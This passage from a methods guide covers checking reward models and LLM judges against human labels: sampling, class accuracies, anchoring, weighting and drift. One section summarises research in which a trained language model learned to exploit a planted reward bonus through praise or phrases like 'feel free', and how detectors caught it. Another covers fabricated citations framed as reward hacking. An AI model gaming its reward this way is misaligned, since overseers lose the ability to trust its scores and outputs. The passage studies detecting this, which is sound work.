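
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 outputs without an error, the limit is 15% by the approximation and 13.9% by the exact formula. The example model is wrong on 9.3% of outputs, so finding no errors in 20 outputs wouldn't rule out a higher error rate than that.

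The limit applies to errors as a share of all outputs, not as a share of the bad ones. If 100 random outputs contain no errors, false passes make up at most about 3% of all outputs. But only 7.5% of the outputs are bad, so the model could still be passing 40% of those (3/7.5). In general, with π as the share of good outputs,

highest false pass rate not ruled out ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − π))

If 7.5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of fewer than 40 without errors doesn't rule out even a model that passes everything. The rule of three can bound the error rate on bad outputs if n counts only the bad outputs in the sample. The model would have to reject 59 bad outputs without a miss to show that it passes fewer than about 5% of them, and a random sample would need almost 800 outputs to contain that many. Deliberately adding more bad outputs to the sample reduces the total number that someone has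 to read.

The rule also assumes that the samples were chosen at random. Twenty outputs from the top of a log file may all come from the same user or the same hour, in which case they can't be used to put an upper limit on the error rate for other outputs.

### Reading only the high-scoring outputs

Developers often read the highest-scoring outputs, because training reinforces them and best-of-N sampling returns them. If all of these outputs score above the pass threshold, reading them can reveal false passes but not false rejections, which score below the threshold.

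It also leaves both class accuracies unknown. Suppose the developer reads all 944 of the example model's passes and correctly finds 888 good and 56 bad ones, but doesn't read the 56 rejected outputs. The class accuracies then depend on what those contain:

| The 56 rejected outputs | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All good | 94.1% | 0% |
| 37 good, 19 bad (as in the example) | 96.0% | 25.3% |
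| All bad | 100% | 50.0% |

The developer can calculate precision exactly and can use the number of rejected outputs to put limits on the class accuracies. But even with 944 careful judgments, the developer can't tell a model that catches half of the bad outputs from one that catches none. Reading only rejected outputs, by contrast, can reveal false rejections but no false passes. Reading only the highest-scored and lowest-scored outputs leaves out those near the threshold, where a reasonably good model makes most of its errors.

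High-scoring outputs are still a good place to look for signs that a system is exploiting its reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied such exploitation by building a deliberate weakness into the reward. An LLM judge graded each output normally, producing the "clean reward", and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of itself. The language model in training learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings.

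The researchers then asked other language models to detect the exploitation from the training records. In one method, similar to a spot check, a model read three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. It missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, whether or not it saw the scores. Detectors that chose what to read and counted how often a phrase appeared found the exploitation in all six. These detectors could also compare different stages of training, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from reading more outputs. Human readers might do better or worse than either method.

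Some shortcuts are hard to recognize in a single output. In one run, the system learned to end its answers with an invitation such as "feel free", which looks like ordinary politeness. The invitation became suspicious only because it was rare early in training and common later. Wang and colleagues therefore advise auditors to measure how common a suspected shortcut is at several stages of training, as well as inspecting the latest high-scoring outputs.

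### Seeing the score before judging the output

In a spot check, the score usually appears next to the output, which can anchor the reader's judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarizes the explanation by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people's estimates move toward a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one, because they start from it and adjust too little. A reader who would have given an output 5 out of 10 may find the reward model's 7 acceptable and record no disagreement.

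Anchoring, like rechecking only the disagreements, inflates apparent accuracy most on the rare class. If the reader accepts the example model's label on 30% of the outputs where they would otherwise have disagreed, the model's apparent overall accuracy rises by less than three points, but its apparent accuracy on negatives rises from 25% to 43%.

#### A favorable reading of higher agreement

Agreement was higher after people had seen a model's labels, and Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) took this as evidence in *Value FULCRA* that the labels were good. They built a data set of 5,000 language-model answers labeled for the human values behind them, partly to train a model that could serve as a reward model. GPT-4 produced most of the labels, marking 58 value items for each answer as supported, opposed or unrelated.

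To check GPT-4's labels, three people with master's degrees in psychology first labeled 200 answers from scratch. Their labels were about as consistent with each other as GPT-4's labels from different prompts were, at around 0.65 for the 58 items. The same three people then revised GPT-4's labels and agreed with each other much more, although the paper gives no figure. Yao and colleagues conclude that this confirms that GPT-4's labels are valid.

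Three annotators who start from the same GPT-4 labels will agree more than if they had labeled from scratch, even if those labels are poor, as long as each of them leaves most labels unchanged. Checking 58 items per answer is tedious, which gives annotators a reason to accept any label that isn't clearly wrong. We would expect higher agreement whether GPT-4 was right or the annotators deferred to it.

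The annotators made few changes where GPT-4 had been consistent across prompts. This is some evidence that they checked the labels carefully, since simple deference wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. A stronger test would compare GPT-4's labels with labels people made from scratch, or insert wrong labels and count how many the annotators corrected.

#### A controlled experiment

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how suggestions affect annotators in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people assigned themes to each of 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination. A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators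 also assigned, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the majority of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B, another general model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the comparison with its suggestions. The unaided majority found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 quotations, while the majority with GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The annotators didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

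Some of the increase may reflect better labels. The health data had 20 possible themes, and a suggestion can remind an annotator of one they overlooked. The experiment had no independently correct answers, so it can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a deliberately subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist the suggestions more. Still, annotators' agreement with a model is not independent evidence that its answers are right if they saw those answers first.

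*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that seeing a model's labels had a much weaker effect. Two annotators reviewed a language model's labels for sentiment and emotion on 40 texts, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When they labeled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore let the annotators see the labels for the next 160 texts. With two people and so few texts, the study can't rule out a substantial effect. The annotators had also seen the model's labels in the first phase, so they may have learned how it tended to label.

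A model can also influence a reader's judgment when the reader hasn't seen its score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people labeled data for a family of reward models. The annotators worked from attributes and guidelines that a language model had written for each pair of outputs. They could consult other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. This may have helped with difficult questions of fact or code, but it means the human labels were not fully independent of language models. The team used a separate human-labeled set only for "sanity checking" during development. The evidence for the finished reward models comes mainly from seven established benchmarks, on which the strongest model did better than earlier open ones.

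### When the authors are the only annotators

Researchers who grade outputs for their own paper know the task well and are likely to read carefully, but they also know which result would support the paper. If they wrote the grading instructions, they may interpret them differently from the eventual users and overlook the same faults that the instructions leave out.

Wang and colleagues checked their clean reward on 24 evaluation steps, randomly selected from different training runs. Two of the paper's authors divided the work of scoring the model's responses, using the judge's instructions. The clean reward differed from their scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that the clean reward "accurately mirrors human judgment".

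This was more than a spot check because it used random selection and reported an agreement figure. The figure supports the modest conclusion that, in those 24 steps, the judge applied the instructions much as one of two authors would have. It doesn't show whether the instructions capture what other people value in an answer. Wang and colleagues also don't report hiding the judge's scores from the two authors, so anchoring may have reduced the difference between the authors' scores and the judge's.

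The average error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores varied. If the authors' scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, a judge that always gave the average score would have an average error of about 0.096. And because the two authors divided the work, we can't compare the judge's error with how much they differed from each other.

A reward model can have a small average error and still fail on a rare class, just as it can with high overall accuracy. If rewards could only be 0 or 1, the mean absolute error would equal the share of wrong verdicts, which is 0.093 for the example model. The clean reward uses a finer scale, so its errors may be spread more evenly, but the average can't show whether they are. Even if none of the 24 steps had contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 12%, by the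 rule of three.

The paper's main findings don't depend entirely on this check. The researchers can measure how much bonus the system is collecting by subtracting the clean reward from the reward with the bonus, which cancels out the clean judge's errors. Models that exploited the bonus also scored lower on a separate test of instruction following, between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. The clean judge's accuracy matters more for the claim that quality stagnated or declined at a particular point in training.

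Elsewhere in the same paper, five authors labeled responses under better conditions. Each independently marked whether a known shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses, after practicing on separate examples and without seeing the reward or the training step. On average, any two of them agreed 85.1% of the time. This is good evidence that people with a shared definition can recognize the shortcuts, but it doesn't validate the clean reward, because the authors didn't judge the quality of the responses.

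Bhattarai and colleagues state that they did not measure their judge's agreement with people or with other judges, and they do not claim that it was reliable. After training, their model's average reward on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7% of the maximum, but the same judge had supplied the rewards during training, so the model may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. In a single training run, accuracy on four tests with known answers also rose by about five points on average. This is better evidence, and it suggests that training against the judge made the model more capable, but it does not show how often people would agree with the judge's scores.

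## Designing a systematic comparison with annotators

A systematic comparison should give the reward model's accuracy separately for outputs people consider good and outputs they consider bad, each with a known margin of error. Most of the decisions that make these figures trustworthy come before labeling starts.

### Fixing the question, the attributes and the threshold

Developers first need to decide what they will use the reward model's scores for. To filter training examples, they need the accuracy on each class at the filter's threshold. If they want to pick the best of eight answers, they don't need a threshold, but they do need people's judgments of all eight answers to the same prompt. The steps below are for pass-or-fail decisions.

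For each attribute, developers write down what makes an output acceptable, how to treat borderline cases and which score counts as a pass. People's criteria tend to drift as they grade, so a pilot round of perhaps 50 outputs helps improve the instructions. The pilot labels don't belong in the comparison.

Developers should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. They could require, for example, that the reward model reject at least half of the bad outputs and pass at least 95% of the good ones. This is better than requiring a minimum overall accuracy, which a rule that passes every output may meet.

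### Sampling the outputs that the model will score

Annotators should label a random sample of the outputs the reward model will score in use. For a filter, these are all the outputs in the pool to be filtered. For best-of-N sampling, they are all N candidates, including those the system doesn't return. For reinforcement learning, they are outputs from several stages of training, because the system being trained changes over time.

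Several outputs for one prompt are less informative than the same number for different prompts, because a reward model that is wrong about one output is often wrong about similar ones. If each prompt has k outputs, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured overall accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with a different prompt for every output. With eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 1,280 outputs for 160 prompts give about as precise an estimate as 410 outputs for different prompts.

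### How many labels the comparison needs

The margin of error for a class accuracy depends on the number of labels in that class. For an accuracy a measured on m labels, a 95% interval extends to either side by about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/m)

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy a measured on m outputs is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/m), which is largest when a is 50%. At that accuracy, a margin of ten percentage points requires m = 0.25 × (1.96/0.10)², or about 96 outputs. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, a random sample needs about 1,280 outputs (96/0.075) to contain 96 bad ones.

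| Margin for accuracy on negatives | Negative labels needed | Random outputs if 20% are bad | If 7.5% are bad | If 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 43 | 215 | 570 | 4,300 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 480 | 1,280 | 9,600 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 1,920 | 5,120 | 38,400 |

The 1,280 outputs would also include about 1,184 good ones. If the model passes 96% of those, the margin of error for accuracy on positives is only 1.1 points, so annotators would spend most of their time on outputs where additional labels are least useful.

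The Wilson interval is more reliable than this formula for small samples and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. It gives 17% to 36% for the example model, which rejected 19 of 75 bad outputs.

### Enriching the rare class

Developers can label fewer outputs by sampling more heavily from groups that are likely to contain bad ones. They then have to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

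Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 outputs, passes 9,400 and rejects 600. Annotators label 200 random outputs from each group. They find 12 bad outputs among the passes and 60 good ones among the rejections. Each labeled pass represents 9,400/200 = 47 outputs, and each labeled rejection represents 600/200 = 3.

| | Labeled outputs | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 188 | 47 | 8,836 |
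| False passes | 12 | 47 | 564 |
| Correct rejections | 140 | 3 | 420 |
| False rejections | 60 | 3 | 180 |

Without the weights, the class accuracies are badly wrong:

| | Weights ignored | Weights used |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on negatives | 140/152 = 92.1% | 420/984 = 42.7% |
| Accuracy on positives | 188/248 = 75.8% | 8,836/9,016 = 98.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 328/400 = 82.0% | 9,256/10,000 = 92.6% |
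| Overall accuracy of passing everything | 248/400 = 62.0% | 9,016/10,000 = 90.2% |

The unweighted figures suggest a strict model that catches nearly every bad output. In fact the model misses more than half of them.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such weighting gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy as long as the sampling within each group is random, even if the score that defines the groups is inaccurate. The paper reports a test on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points when each group supplied the same number of answers and 2.46 points when larger groups supplied more. Sampling small groups more heavily therefore makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise. In the example above, its margin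 of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 2.6 for 400 outputs drawn at random from the whole set.

#### Choosing the groups

Sampling by the model's own verdict only slightly improves the estimate of accuracy on negatives. The 95% interval around 42.7% is about 30% to 56%, compared with about 28% to 58% for 400 outputs drawn at random from the whole set. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false passes, of which the annotators found only 12.

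A better division separates passes that are likely to be wrong from the rest. Suppose the 1,400 lowest-scoring passes contain 350 of the 564 false ones. If annotators label 100 of those 1,400, 200 of the other passes and 100 rejections, the interval narrows to about 33% to 53%, with the total still 400 labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of output where an LLM judge's ratings are less predictable. Every group still needs some labels, because weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

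#### What unweighted figures mean

In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), an LLM judge sorted about 143,616 claims that language models had made about users into four classes, such as "fabricated". A person labeled 100 claims from each class the judge had assigned, and agreed with the judge on 89.8% of the 400. If that figure is unweighted, it is the average of the judge's accuracy within each assigned class. It equals the judge's accuracy on all the claims only if the judge assigned the classes equally often or was equally accurate in each.

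An even sample can still be the right choice for checking every kind of verdict. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) takes 15 items from each of nine models and spreads them evenly over an LLM judge's possible grades. The paper states that its agreement figures describe this sample, not the judge's average agreement over the benchmark.

### Blind labels from more than one annotator

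Annotators should see the prompt and the output but not the score, which could anchor their judgment. Knowing which system wrote the output could also bias them, so the experts who checked the scientific-laws judge saw neither its grades nor the models' names. In an enriched sample, annotators also shouldn't know which group an output came from, so developers can shuffle the groups together.

At least two people should label each output independently, and a third can settle their disagreements. To save money, some researchers have a second person label only part of the sample, but that part can easily be too small. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human labels on 152 responses, 30 of which were labeled by two people. The two people had a kappa of 0.395 with each other and of 0.405 to 0.469 with the judge. The paper concludes that most of the disagreement comes from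 ambiguous cases rather than a systematic fault in the judge. That may be right, but if the labels were about evenly split, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.395 on 30 responses runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the two people could agree with each other much more or much less than either does with the judge.

Label errors distort accuracy most on the rare class, and they do even more harm when the labels carry large weights. In the weighting example, each false pass represents 47 outputs. If annotators mislabel 3% of good outputs as bad, about six of the 12 apparent false passes are really good, and the model's true accuracy on negatives is closer to 60% than to 43%. Additional annotators are therefore most useful for checking passed outputs that someone has labeled bad, along with a random sample of the other passes to catch bad outputs mislabeled as good.

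### Intervals, attributes and the pass-everything rule

Bad outputs can be much rarer on one attribute than on another, so developers may have to enrich the sample separately for each. Checking more attributes also raises the chance of a misleading result. Four attributes with two classes each require eight 95% intervals. If the intervals are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one misses the true value (1 − 0.95^8).

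Developers should compare the model's overall accuracy with that of the pass-everything rule on the same labels. Choi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5, used as an LLM judge, correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the multiple-choice questions. That sounds good, but about 80.5% of the answers were right, so accepting all of them would have done nearly as well. (The reference here was an answer key instead of human labels.)

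The model and the pass-everything rule differ only on the outputs that the model rejects. McNemar's test compares the number of these outputs on which the model is right with the number on which the rule is right. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right on any one of these outputs. In the original example of 1,000 outputs, the reward model was right in 19 of its rejections and wrong in 37, so the rule did better. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two were equally accurate (p ≈ 0.02).

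One baseline for ratings is to give every output the same rating. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that this baseline matched the human ratings in HelpSteer2 60.0% of the time, while five automated judges that read the outputs matched them only 39% to 55% of the time.

### A citation judge checked twice

Many of these steps appear in Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which investigates whether language models invent more sources after training on human preferences. Twelve open models answered 900 questions in four versions each, and their answers contained 40,840 citations. Software looked up every citation in databases of papers and court cases. An LLM judge with web access then examined the 31,980 citations that the software hadn't confirmed. The study didn't use a trained reward model. In the terms used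 here, a real citation has a positive label and a fabricated one has a negative label.

Naboulsi had required at least 90% agreement with human labels before using the judge on the full set. In a blind check of 50 citations from a pilot, the software and judge together agreed with the labels on 48, or 96%. The software alone agreed on 46%, so the judge clearly helped.

Of the 50 citations, 44 were real, so calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The system got four more citations right than that, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). That p-value implies that the system was right about all 44 real citations and caught four of the six fabricated ones. The 95% interval for four out of six runs from 30% to 90%, so the check couldn't show whether the system caught most fabrications or missed most of them.

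#### The enriched sample

Naboulsi then labeled 150 citations from the main study, again blind. The citations came from four groups, with fabrications oversampled. Weighted accuracy was 0.719 for the system and 0.546 for a simple rule that calls every citation real. The system alone was right on 57 citations, and the rule alone was right on 21.

McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.00006, but the sample includes extra fabricated citations, which puts a rule that never reports fabrications at a disadvantage. The weighted difference of 17 points is better evidence that the system beats the rule on the study's own mix of citations.

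The system caught 57 of 73 fabrications, or 78.1% (95% interval 67% to 86%). The published counts imply that it accepted 55 of 76 real citations, or 72%, so it was slightly less accurate on real citations than on fabricated ones.

The 78.1% appears to be an unweighted count, and weighting would probably lower it. Citations that the software had confirmed as real made up 13% of the sample (20 of 150) but 22% of the whole set. The system accepted these without consulting the judge, and it was wrong about 8 of the 20. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the software and called a citation real.

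A check limited to the judge's own verdicts would have missed this weakness. After finding it, Naboulsi had the judge examine 6,852 of the citations that the software had confirmed. The correction raised the study's main estimate from 33.5 to 47.8 percentage points. (It measures how much more a request for citations increased fabrication in models with further training than in those without.)

The system's accuracy was 96% in the first check and 71.9% in the second, but the checks differed too much to show that its accuracy fell. The first used pilot answers, while the second used answers from the main study's models. The second sample was also enriched, and its labeling protocol was stricter because the annotator didn't see any evidence the system had already collected.

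Naboulsi was the only annotator in both checks and acknowledges this as a limitation. Without a second person's labels, we can't tell how many of the system's apparent errors are cases where informed people would disagree. Blinding prevents an author from copying the system's verdicts, but it doesn't remove any shared assumption about what counts as fabricated.

#### The judge changed during the study

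The judge's behavior also shifted while it worked through the 31,980 citations. The records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi used their order to divide the run into three periods:

| | First 16,500 citations | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with no recorded checking | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Called real | 46.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Called fabricated | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Called unverifiable | 16.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

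In the middle period the judge more often gave a verdict without looking anything up. It then went back to checking about as often as before, but the share of citations it called fabricated stayed high. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the judge itself, or its access to sources, must have changed. There are too few human labels to show whether its accuracy changed. The judge's accuracy was 86% on 71 citations from the first period and 73% on 30 from the second, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 30 points.

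Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 500 citations from the first two periods, using the same prompts, to separate changes in the judge from differences between citations. Only nine of the 421 citations it had originally called real or fabricated switched between those verdicts. Most of the changes were to or from "unverifiable". The clear verdicts were more stable than the table suggests, but the judge's treatment of doubtful cases had changed, so a check on citations from one period wouldn't have been representative of the whole run.

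### Publishing the full table

Ban, Hsu and colleagues show how much readers can learn from a full table of verdicts and labels. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), they trained image generators with several rewards, one of which penalizes unrequested additions. That penalty applies only if an LLM classifier, which sorts prompts and doesn't score images, decides that the user wants the prompt followed strictly.

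Two of the authors labeled 400 prompts without seeing the classifier's answers. They and the classifier agreed on 89.5% of the prompts about whether the user wanted strict adherence. The paper also publishes the full three-way table, which reduces to this:

| | Classifier: strict | Classifier: not strict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: strict | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Human label: not strict | 20 | 258 | 278 |

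The classifier was right on 82% of the strict prompts (100/122) and 93% of the others (258/278), so it was less accurate on the prompts the reward is meant for. Its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 69.5% for always answering "not strict".

In the three-way version of the table, the classifier's totals are exactly 120, 160 and 120, which suggests that the researchers chose the prompts by the classifier's answer, as in the weighting example. If so, the 82% accuracy on strict prompts needs a correction. For example, if the classifier calls only 10% of all prompts strict, instead of the 30% in the sample, that accuracy would be about 54%. Readers can make this correction from the full table and the classifier's usual share of "strict" answers, but not from the 89.5% alone.

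### Why a second model can't replace the annotators

An LLM judge costs far less than a team of annotators, but it can replace them in checking a reward model only if the judge and the reward model make different mistakes. Suppose a judge replaces the annotators on the original 1,000 outputs. It correctly labels every good output and the 19 bad ones that the reward model rejects, but it also accepts 50 of the reward model's 56 false passes. It would then label only 25 outputs negative, and the reward model's accuracy on negatives would appear to be 19/25, or 76%, instead of 25%.

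Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often automated judges make the same mistakes. They compared three LLM judges with two classifier-like models, Jev (also used in the safety-judge study) and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without an explanation. All five graded the same 5,003 human-labeled pairs of output and criterion.

The researchers selected Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets with graded scales. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. To estimate the agreement expected if errors were independent, the researchers counted how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human label. The estimate was 50.3%. For the Decider, the observed agreement was 86.5% and the expected agreement was 47.9%. Larger models from the same companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident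 errors.

Some of Jev's confident errors may not be errors. On outputs that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of them. But developers still can't learn what people think from the judges. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the LLM judges had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another and only 0.31 with the human ratings.

A second model can still help choose which outputs annotators label. If it flags an output that the reward model passed, that output can go into a group with a higher sampling rate. Annotators then decide which model was right, and the weights keep the final estimate unbiased.

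### Separate labels for choosing thresholds and prompts

If developers try several thresholds or prompts on the test labels and report the best result, they overstate the model's accuracy, because the best result is partly luck. Suppose nine prompts are all 86% accurate, and developers test each on 150 outputs. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will appear about 90% accurate on average. Real prompts for the same model share many errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

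Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) chose a judge this way in *Darwin Mobile Agent*. They needed an LLM judge to reward an AI system for completing tasks on a phone, and tested nine ways of presenting the recorded actions to the judge. The test set had 147 recordings of tasks in English and 149 in Chinese, with human labels for success. The best F1 scores they reported, on these same recordings, were 0.91 in English and 0.85 in Chinese.

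Different versions won in the two languages, so each language can serve as a rough check on the choice made in the other:

| Version of the judge | F1, English | F1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version with the full recording | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Best in English (marks where the system tapped) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Best in Chinese (marks and summaries) | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The version that scored best in English leads the basic version by 0.04 in English but only 0.01 in Chinese. The version that scored best in Chinese leads it by 0.03 in Chinese and not at all in English. The languages may need different versions, but we would also expect this pattern if much of each lead were luck. Showing the judge the full recording instead of only the final state helped much more, and in both languages, so that improvement is probably real.

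Choosing a threshold on the test data can also make a system look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps Jev's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses an LLM judge. When they chose the threshold on the test outputs, the system beat the best single judge on HelpSteer2 by 0.6 points. When they chose it on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the system did 0.9 points worse than the best single judge.

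The simplest solution is to set some labels aside before trying any thresholds or prompts and use them only once. If there are too few labels for that, developers can repeatedly split them into halves, choose the settings on one half, test on the other and average the results. All outputs generated from the same prompt should stay in the same half, or the test will include near-copies of outputs that influenced the choice.

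### When to repeat the comparison

Per-class accuracies apply to one version of the reward model and one source of outputs, so developers need new labels after they retrain the system or it starts to serve different users.

For reinforcement learning, developers should have people label new outputs at several points during training, because a single check beforehand isn't enough. These should include early points, which the human audit in the safety-judge study left out.

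The scoring model can change too. A trained reward model with fixed weights keeps giving nearly the same scores, but a company can update the model behind an LLM judge without renaming it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the models they used may return different verdicts in the future under the same names. A judge that searches the web can also give different verdicts when websites block it, even if the model stays the same.

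To detect such changes, developers can keep a fixed set of labeled outputs and score it again at regular intervals. They first need to know how much the verdicts vary without any update. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the LLM judges, gave the same verdict in repeated runs on only 71 of 82 cases, while about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once over five runs. Developers can also record the time and model version with every score. Without such records, Naboulsi had to reconstruct the judge's history from the order of its answers.

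A fixed set of labeled outputs can reveal changes in the scoring model, but measuring its accuracy on new kinds of output requires fresh labels. Developers need about 140 bad outputs in each of the two comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy on bad outputs from 80% to 65%.
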